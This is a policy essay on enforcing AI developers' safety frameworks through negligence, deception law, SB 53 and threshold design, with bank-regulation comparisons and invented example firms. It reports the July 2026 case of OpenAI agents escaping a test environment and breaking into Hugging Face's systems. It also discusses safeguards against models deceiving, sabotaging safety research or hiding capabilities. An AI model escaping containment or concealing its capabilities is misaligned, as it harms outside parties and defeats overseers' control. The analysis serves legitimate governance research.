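The hospital group could sue Alder for negligence even though the two had no contract. Alder's framework would help the group's case because it shows that Alder recognised the danger and had identified a way to reduce it. Courts often let juries see a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care required. But breaking a company rule isn't automatically negligent, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does.

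The hospital group would find it hardest to prove that the missing safeguard caused its loss. It would have to show how the thieves got in and that SL4 would probably have stopped them. Alder would reply that the criminals could have attacked with another company's model. It might also argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from criminals, though that argument is weaker if Alder foresaw this crime in its framework. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, but a patient injured during the attack could avoid that limit.

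Florida has already combined negligence with fraud and consumer-protection claims in a suit against OpenAI. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a ten-count complaint that names OpenAI's chief executive personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, so it won't settle whether a company owes a duty to people harmed by stolen weights.

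A federal AI law wouldn't necessarily end negligence and deception claims. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, but it would preserve common-law remedies and generally applicable laws, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Negligence is a common-law claim, and state deception laws apply to all kinds of business, so both would probably survive.

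### Undertakings to state attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. This gave California and Delaware unusual bargaining power when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) says the state secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California. The arrangement also relies on a safety committee of the nonprofit's board, which can halt the release of a model.

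An attorney general who finds a breach can ask a court to make the company comply, without proving that any customer was misled or harmed. But a commitment to prioritise safety doesn't set a security standard for a model's weights, and the committee can halt a release but doesn't have to. If OpenAI shipped a model without a promised safeguard, it could say that the committee had considered the matter and approved the launch. California's November lawsuit relies on consumer and nuisance law, although the state's attorney general had negotiated these concessions only a year earlier.

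Alder was never a charity, so no state had this opportunity to bargain with it. A state could still obtain an undertaking by settling a deception case, and could insist that Alder reach SL4 before its next launch and prove it to an outside inspector. If a judge made those terms part of a court order, Alder would risk punishment for contempt by breaking them. The undertaking would then work much like an FTC order, with the state choosing the safeguard in advance.

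### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump said they were "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH.

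The Accord is unenforceable on its face because no statute requires companies to keep it or penalizes them for breaking it. It doesn't look like a contract either, because the companies offered voluntary commitments and the government didn't buy anything in return. If a signatory never appoints an auditor, neither the president nor the public can sue it for breaking the Accord.

Signing the Accord could still matter in a deception case. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow international privacy programmes, such as the EU–US Privacy Shield. Those false claims were unlawful even though joining was voluntary. If Alder signed the Accord and then told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could use that statement against it. The signature would help show what Alder meant by "auditor" and that it knew what it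 had promised.

The signature alone would be weaker evidence. Alder would argue that it made the commitment to the White House, not to consumers, and that everyone present had called it voluntary. Privacy Shield companies had to certify their compliance publicly every year, which gave the FTC a clear statement to test. The Accord would be much more useful in court if its signatories had to publish a similar certification.

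### Would enforcement teach companies to promise less?

One objection to enforcing these promises is that companies will respond by making weaker ones. After one lawsuit over SL4, Alder's lawyers would replace "we will reach SL4 before deployment" with "we aim to maintain appropriate security". The public would lose a useful commitment, and the next model might be less safe. Partly for this reason, some courts refuse to treat a company's internal rules as proof of negligence. If they did, a company that set itself a strict standard and narrowly missed it could end up worse off than one that set no standard.

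But enforcement most discourages promises from developers who expect to be caught breaking them. Suppose a firm promise of SL4 would bring a developer $20 million in extra sales, and being caught breaking it would cost $100 million in penalties. A developer that sees a 2% chance of being caught expects to lose $2 million, so the promise is worth making. A developer that sees a 40% chance expects to lose $40 million and should stay silent. Customers can then learn something from which companies make the promise. Without enforcement, both developers would promise SL4 and customers couldn't tell them apart.

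The argument is weaker for safeguards that nobody knows how to build yet. Even a careful developer might see a 40% chance of missing SL4 by its launch date, and it would be unfortunate if that risk stopped it from setting a public target. It could instead promise to publish its progress every quarter and to say before launch whether it had reached SL4, which it can do even if the research goes badly.

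A company that promises nothing can still face legal action. Negligence law requires reasonable care, whatever a company has said in public. In a 1932 case, a court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. A court could likewise find Alder careless for protecting a dangerous model badly, even if its framework had never mentioned SL4. The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. However, neither rule gives a developer a precise security level to meet, as a good framework does.

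Deception law also leaves a company free to abandon a safety promise openly. If Alder had announced on 1 March that it was launching without SL4, it would have avoided the strongest deception and securities claims. The weights would have been just as easy to steal, but customers, investors and the government would have known about the danger three months before the theft.

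## Have developers kept to their own thresholds so far?

By early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have found that a developer broke its own frontier safety framework. This is weak evidence of compliance, because outsiders can rarely see what a company did and the laws that would let officials check are new.

Developers can fall short in ways that need different remedies. Suppose Rowan, an invented developer, promises that an outside firm will test any model above its hacking threshold before release. If Rowan releases such a model without the test, it has **broken a rule**, and a penalty is the obvious response. If Rowan instead gives the model to 5,000 paying customers and argues that this "preview" isn't a release, it has **read the rule narrowly**. A penalty is harder to justify because Rowan may be right about the wording, so a clearer rule may be the better remedy.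 If the model damages another company's systems during training, before Rowan has any plans to release it, Rowan has kept its promise but its model has **caused a harm that no rule addressed**. Only a new rule or a general duty of care would help in that case.

### What companies could show for their White House promises

The broadest study of whether AI companies keep their promises looks at commitments that are older and simpler than capability thresholds. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, including on testing, security for model weights and public reporting, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all sixteen companies on what the companies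 themselves had published by the end of 2024.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. Companies did particularly badly on security for model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had agreements that let a federal testing body examine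 their models directly.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't prove the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

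The average therefore measures how much companies can show, which may be more or less than they have done.

### Why a good framework doesn't prove good conduct

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks themselves. It rated twelve against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The gap between the typical framework and the best current practice was widest on governance.

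| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: limits on risk and ways to measure it | 17% | 39% |

These scores rate the companies' documents, not their conduct, and a low-scoring framework may be easier to follow than a high-scoring one. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. The researchers list the possible gap between documents and practice as a limitation, and note that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality.

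The governance scores are relevant to compliance, though. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company with neither may have nobody responsible for noticing that staff have stopped following the framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute about compliance began when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 made developers' frameworks binding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

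OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. OpenAI tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real vulnerabilities, and longer operations in a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the alert line on all three; its predecessor had not been consistent enough. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it couldn't rule this out and treated it as High as a precaution.

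OpenAI also wrote that this decision activated the safeguards for the High level, so it would have struggled to argue later that a precautionary rating didn't count.

OpenAI did apply several safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI was also reserving sensitive uses for vetted security professionals and delaying full access for outside software, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

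These measures all protect against people misusing the model, but the dispute concerned a clause meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

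OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. It said a model needs these safeguards only if it is High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model.

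For a model treated as High in cybersecurity, the two readings work out as follows:

| Long-range autonomy | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The model lacks it | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| Tests can't settle the question | Safeguards required | Unclear; OpenAI released the model without them |

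There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading, since a model that hacks well but can't work on its own for long has less opportunity to carry out a harmful plan of its own. But OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model that benefited from it. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him at all.

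The last row of the table may be the most important. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If GPT-5.3-Codex did have long-range autonomy, OpenAI broke the rule even under its own interpretation.

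OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but when it couldn't measure long-range autonomy definitively, it accepted the lack of a positive result as enough evidence that the model didn't have that ability. If OpenAI had applied the cautious approach to both, it would have needed the disputed safeguards under either reading. A framework can prevent this kind of dispute by specifying what the company must assume about each condition when its tests are inconclusive.

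A court hearing the case under SB 53 would have to decide what the clause meant. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. If a court disagreed, SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI from a penalty for saying it had complied. But the exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed that it hadn't.

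The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December. The public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the narrower reading of its rule, but doesn't establish that the company broke it.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it. The group could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a rating. Companies that disclose less give critics less evidence, which is a reason not to judge a company's behavior by the number of public disputes.

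### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI learned it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face reported the attack.

This case is the closest of the three to a harm that no rule addressed. Refusal training and monitoring of customers' requests are meant to stop outsiders from misusing a released model. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes such protections while it trains and experiments with models. A developer may have good reason to do this, because it can't measure a model's full hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. But without those protections, the safety of everyone outside the company depends on the test environment. After the break-in, OpenAI decided to require safety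 reviews before employees use a model, whatever its self-improvement rating, which also suggests that its earlier rules had left a gap.

Whether the rules covered the break-in is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported later in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, the same safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the framework required them for the models involved in July and OpenAI hadn't implemented them, it broke a rule. If OpenAI left them out because it was still relying on its February interpretation, the break-in would show how a narrow reading of the framework can leave a real danger uncovered.

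California also alleges that OpenAI broke rules, but its complaint refers to the company's "internal policies". SB 53 makes only the published framework binding, so a company could violate an internal testing policy without violating the framework. This may be one reason the state sued under broader laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned model activity, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

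Even a company that installs the monitoring it has promised may fail to notice a problem. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general quote a press report in which people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. An inspector who checked only whether the monitoring system was running would miss this. A better check would be to plant a harmless warning in the logs and time how long staff take to respond.

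### When OpenAI paused work on Astra

There is also some evidence that a company has acted on its thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could add stronger security controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the improvements required "substantial engineering work". This is roughly how an if-then commitment should operate, and it placed a real burden on OpenAI.

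It is harder to tell whether the pause fulfilled the framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only some internal work. The pause came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when state officials were already asking questions. It shows that OpenAI will accept a delay under those conditions, but is weaker evidence of what the company would do without them.

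### Enforcement up to December 2026

State officials have opened several cases against OpenAI, though none is known to rest directly on a failure to follow a framework under SB 53:

- On 4 August, the attorneys general behind the multistate letter told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law.
- On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.
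- Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This would impose a safeguard on OpenAI whether or not its framework contained one.
- California served a subpoena around the start of October and sued in November. Besides the penalties it is seeking, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is challenging.

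A subpoena is a demand for information, not a finding that a company has broken the law. By early December, no official had announced an enforcement action under SB 53 against any other developer, and the European Commission had imposed no sanctions under its AI rules.

An SB 53 investigation could still be under way in private. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office is investigating the break-in and also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws.

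Even with subpoenas, California has struggled to get evidence from OpenAI. The state alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The Attorney General's office says it therefore doesn't know the full scope of the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. A case over GPT-5.3-Codex would depend on similar internal records, including the results of OpenAI's substitute tests for autonomy and a list of the safeguards running inside the company on 5 February.

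## Would companies set their thresholds high to avoid the duties?

If reaching a threshold obliges a company to report to the government, admit examiners or restrict a model, the company can postpone these duties by placing the threshold higher. The argument that companies would do this rests on three premises:

1. The duties cost the company money or time.
2. The company decides where the threshold lies.
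3. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it lies too high.

If all three hold, thresholds should drift upward, even if nobody lies. A company can usually defend setting a threshold at any of several levels, and its managers will find the reasons for a higher one more persuasive if a lower one would delay their work.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the duty. A confidential notice takes a few days of paperwork, which is hardly worth avoiding. But companies will also consider what a notice might lead to. If one notice in ten led to restrictions that cost the company $500 million, the expected cost of sending one would be $50 million.

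The second premise is true of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and partly true of the European rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* supports the third premise by pointing out that companies often rely on their own unpublished tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, including about safety practices and testing before release. Independent testing would weaken this premise, but few outsiders have the access it requires.

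Competition could make the drift worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger, its rivals face pressure to do the same.

### Four ways to postpone a duty

A company controls where the line is, which test measures it, when the test is run and how to read an unclear result. Larch, the invented developer whose model completed 23 of 40 research tasks when 20 would trigger an alert, could have avoided that alert without falsifying anything:

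- **The line.** Larch could have set the alert at 25 tasks.
- **The test.** It could have chosen longer tasks, or counted only those that the model finished without any hints.
- **The timing.** It could have tested the model before connecting it to the company's newest research tools, or tested only once a year.
- **The reading.** It could have called 23 inconclusive and ordered another test.

Outsiders can most easily spot a change to the line, because the company publishes the line. The company makes the other three choices mostly internally. If a law controlled only the line, a company could still use those choices to delay its duties. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was partly about how OpenAI interpreted inconclusive evidence of the model's autonomy.

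A company can also drop a category of danger from its policy altogether. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but hadn't settled on a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic continued to test for it, but its policy no longer committed it to adding safeguards. The change shows how much freedom companies have over what their frameworks cover. It doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding state duties, since no law required it to notify a government on reaching such a threshold.

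### What four months of delay could be worth

In this invented example, a developer called Hazel scores its models on a capability index, and its best score rises by 15 points a year. Once a model reaches Hazel's threshold, state duties cost the company $200 million a month, mainly because it can't use the model for its own research until examiners approve the safeguards.

Hazel raises the threshold by 5 points. Its models gain 15 points a year, so they take four months longer to reach it. At $200 million a month, the delay is worth $800 million to Hazel.

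California's top fine is $1 million per violation. Even if Hazel were certain to pay it once, the delay would leave the company $799 million better off. If a court counted each of 120 days as a separate violation, the maximum would be $120 million in California and $358 million in New York, where each violation after the first can be fined up to $3 million. Both totals are well below the $800 million Hazel would gain from the delay. Hazel probably wouldn't owe anything anyway, because none of the state laws limits how high a company can set its threshold.

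In general, delay pays when

**V > p × S**

where V is the value of the delay, p is the chance of a sanction and S is the size of the sanction. To deter Hazel with a 10% chance of being caught, the sanction would have to exceed $800 million ÷ 0.10 = $8 billion. The largest European fine for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, which would deter Hazel only if the chance of paying it were above 53%.

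If automated research doubled the rise in Hazel's index to 30 points a year, the same 5-point increase in its threshold would gain only two months, worth $400 million. Hazel would have to raise its threshold by 10 points to gain the original four months. But each month might be worth more to a company whose research was moving that fast, especially if it led its rivals by only a few months.

This condition covers only financial costs and benefits. A company may also want to protect its reputation, keep staff who care about safety, or avoid causing a disaster, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict what a company will do.

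### What banks did when their own estimates set their duties

No law yet requires a developer to notify the government when it reaches its own threshold for automated research, so nobody has been able to observe how developers respond to such a duty. The closest evidence comes from banking.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the first international standard, Basel I, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's chance of default with its own models if a supervisor approved them. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

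Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied 1,603 German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021). The 45 banks that adopted the new method made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's own estimate could determine the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others.

This made it possible to compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting within the next 12 months, but the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

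The loans themselves weren't safer. Losses on them were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates banks charged, which suggests the banks knew about risks missing from their official estimates.

Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that an average of 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, but 0.53% did. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed an extra €34.7 billion in capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

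The supervisors had checked the models. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before approval and validate it every year afterwards. Most of the underestimation came from new loans. Banks didn't systematically lower their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Similarly, an AI office that looked only for suspicious changes to old test results might not notice a developer choosing a favourable test for a new model.

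Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, and they consider less deliberate explanations. For example, the bank with the most optimistic estimate of a borrower's risk might offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The recorded estimates would then be too low even if every bank had been honest. But this wouldn't explain why banks charged interest rates that reflected the higher risk. The approved models might also have been too rigid to keep up with events. However, the gap between official risk estimates and actual losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

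### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. The study used loans that several banks had made jointly, so each bank had to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. The data covered 15 large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates of the chance of default could be a full percentage point lower than those of high-capital banks. For a typical loan, this could change risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and other assets added up so that riskier ones count for more) by 33%, and the capital required by a similar amount. Slides presenting the research, also titled *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, give a lower maximum of 20%.

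The bias was stronger for borrowers that weren't publicly traded, where banks had to rely more on judgement. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. If AI developers behaved the same way, a regulator might receive test results that were more favourable and less informative.

The two studies disagree about where banks underestimate risk most. Behn and colleagues found the largest effect among the safest borrowers, because a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found it among riskier borrowers, and argue that banks need a bigger reduction there to save the same amount. Because incentives can explain either result, each is weaker evidence that incentives drive the underestimates.

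There is also evidence that the problem isn't universal. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that their default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied banks' trading instead of their lending in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*. Each bank reports a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and reporting a lower figure reduces its capital requirement. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate figure should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter on average.

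The study used 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Banks exceeded their reported figures 0.54 times a quarter on average, but 1.52 times during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it exceeded its figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter.

One objection is that weak banks might simply have had bad models. Begley and colleagues tested this using a cutoff in the penalty system. A bank that exceeds its figure up to four times in a year stays in the "green" zone, while a fifth time moves it into the "yellow" zone, with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. The quality of a bank's model shouldn't change suddenly at the cutoff, but its incentives do, because a bank in the yellow zone already faces much of the penalty and has less to lose. In the next quarter, banks just above the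 cutoff exceeded their figures almost five times as often as banks just below it.

This suggests that one large penalty for missing a deadline could backfire in an AI law, because a developer that had already incurred it would have little reason to report before its next deadline. A penalty that grows with each week of delay avoids this problem.

Begley and colleagues describe the bank's choice as saving capital now at the risk of a higher charge later. A bank short of capital may take that risk even if the later charge is large, and the study found that banks' reports were least informative during crises. An AI developer in danger of losing its lead might make a similar choice, which would make its threshold least reliable when competition was most intense.

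Banks can also influence the risk they report by choosing how to measure it. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, found that reported trading risk varied with the simulation method and the amount of past data a bank used, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. An AI developer would have a similar choice between tests.

### The Basel output floor

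The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, agreed in 2017 to limit how much banks could gain from using their own models. The main limit, called the output floor, lets a bank use its models but requires the resulting total of risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion in risk-weighted assets and its own models give €55 billion. The floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion. If capital must equal 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs €5.8 billion, compared with €4.4 billion under its own models and €8 billion under the standard method.

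The floor limits the benefit of low estimates but does not remove it. A bank could still save capital by reducing its total from €90 billion to €80 billion. Once the total has fallen to €72.5 billion, lower estimates save the bank no more capital.

The same idea could apply to AI. A developer would choose its own threshold, but state duties would start at a public threshold if the developer reached that one first. This would require a public measure independent of the developer's. Bank supervisors already had one in the standard method, but AI regulators would have to develop theirs.

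### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Researchers could detect the banks' underestimates because borrowers default fairly often. Behn and colleagues compared 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the new method with actual defaults. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rare, and a regulator shouldn't wait for several of them before deciding a threshold was too high. In this respect, developers would have more freedom than banks did.

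AI developers may face more public criticism than banks, though, because they publish their thresholds and much of their reasoning, while banks send their estimates privately to supervisors. An absurdly high threshold could embarrass a company in front of customers and its own employees.

AI developers' incentives also differ from banks'. A bank can slightly reduce the capital it must hold against almost any loan by lowering its risk estimate. An AI developer gains from a lower test score only if its model is close to the threshold, but a slight change in the score may then let it avoid the whole duty. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore concentrate on results just below the threshold.

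The evidence also doesn't show that governments should always set the threshold themselves. Behn and colleagues didn't try to measure whether the reform was good or bad overall. The older Basel I rules encouraged banks to choose riskier loans within each category, because these earned more interest without requiring the bank to hold more capital. A crude government threshold for AI could distort developers' choices too.

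The banking studies suggest a way to check what companies report. The interest rates banks charged showed that they saw more risk than they reported, but German supervisors couldn't see the rates on individual loans. An AI regulator could look for similar evidence in how a developer uses its model and what it tells investors. If a company says a model can't do a researcher's job but has it do most of the company's research, the regulator should ask why.

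### Companies have sometimes declared early

However, AI developers have sometimes applied costly safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stronger protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included filters that blocked dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Such filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

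That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology on similar grounds. It later declared GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity and Astra Critical, and accepted some delay each time.

These decisions are evidence that companies don't always read unclear results in their own favour. But a company can also benefit from declaring that a model is dangerous. The declaration makes the company look responsible and puts it in a better position to defend itself if someone misuses the model. Customers also learn from a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity that the model is unusually good at hacking, which security firms may want. A declaration about automated research might also impress investors, but safeguards that slowed the company's own research would hurt it much more than a filter on customers' requests.

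Outsiders also see only the declarations that companies make, so they can't count the cases in which a company set its threshold a little higher and never had to declare anything.

### Would they declare if it brought state duties?

California's SB 53 provides a partial test, because it legally requires developers to apply the safeguards that follow from their own ratings. The Midas Project used OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex against the company, yet OpenAI declared Astra Critical about seven months later. This suggests that a modest legal risk doesn't necessarily stop companies from declaring that a model has reached a threshold.

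But OpenAI made the Critical declaration after the Hugging Face break-in, when it would have been hard to insist that a more capable model posed little danger.

Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI R&D is another unusual case. Anthropic made the declaration in an IPO prospectus, where securities law gave it a reason for disclosure that would not have applied to a blog post. The declaration also triggered no duty to notify a government or to stop using a model.

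A company that considers only its own interests should declare when the benefits exceed the combined cost of its safeguards and any state duties. Suppose a declaration would bring Hazel $300 million in benefits and require $200 million in safeguards. Hazel would still declare if state duties added $50 million in costs, but not if they added $150 million. These figures are also invented, but they show why lawmakers can't infer from past declarations how companies would respond to much heavier duties.

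A precautionary declaration should therefore trigger only a notice and a short examination at first. Few companies would say "we can't rule it out" if doing so immediately halted their research.

### Which remedies would change the incentive?

A **public floor** limits how long a company can postpone its duties. Suppose the government requires Hazel's duties to begin no more than 2 points above the company's original threshold. Raising the threshold by 5 points would then delay the duties by only 1.6 months, reducing the value of the delay from $800 million to $320 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that common floors would also reduce the pressure to match a weaker rival. Several bills propose public minimums, but a company whose threshold had been stricter than the government's might then relax it to match.

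**Penalties for capabilities found later** would apply if examiners discovered that a model was above the public floor when its developer said it was below. Plosser and Santos note that the rules they studied specified no penalty for banks whose models performed poorly. They cite the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that people will report their own conduct only if the expected punishment for hiding it exceeds the cost of reporting it. Each month of avoided duties is worth $200 million to Hazel, so if examiners had a 25% chance of discovering the delay, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million for each month.

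Such a penalty could be unfair to a careful developer. A model may prove more capable than anyone could have known, for instance because a customer later finds a much better way to use it. The penalty should therefore depend on whether a competent test would have found the capability at the time. A developer that ran the required tests properly and reported the results could be exempt from fines, but would still have to apply the safeguards as soon as the capability was discovered.

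The government could also limit a developer's freedom to choose its own threshold. When a bank's trading losses exceed its reported estimates too often, its capital charge rises in steps. The government could similarly require an AI developer that reported late to use a lower threshold for its next few models. This might deter a rich company better than a fine would, and it would protect the public while the company rebuilt its credibility.

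Lighter treatment for early declaration gives developers more reason to be honest. Begley and colleagues, who also draw on Kaplow and Shavell, explain that an offender may prefer to confess and accept a definite penalty rather than hide the offence and risk a larger one. An AI developer that declares early should face no fine, and could also get a faster examination and keep the notice confidential.

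The government should reward early declaration with less paperwork, shorter waits and lower legal risk. It shouldn't weaken the safeguards themselves, because a developer's honesty about what its model can do doesn't make the weights any harder to steal.

The remedies work better together, as Hazel's invented figures show. Each row below adds a measure to the ones above it:

| Measures in place | Value of delay to Hazel | Chance of sanction | Sanction needed to deter |
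|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A penalty for late discovery | $800 million | 10% | More than $8 billion |
| A public floor 2 points above the original threshold | $320 million | 10% | More than $3.2 billion |
| Outside testing that catches more delays | $320 million | 40% | More than $800 million |
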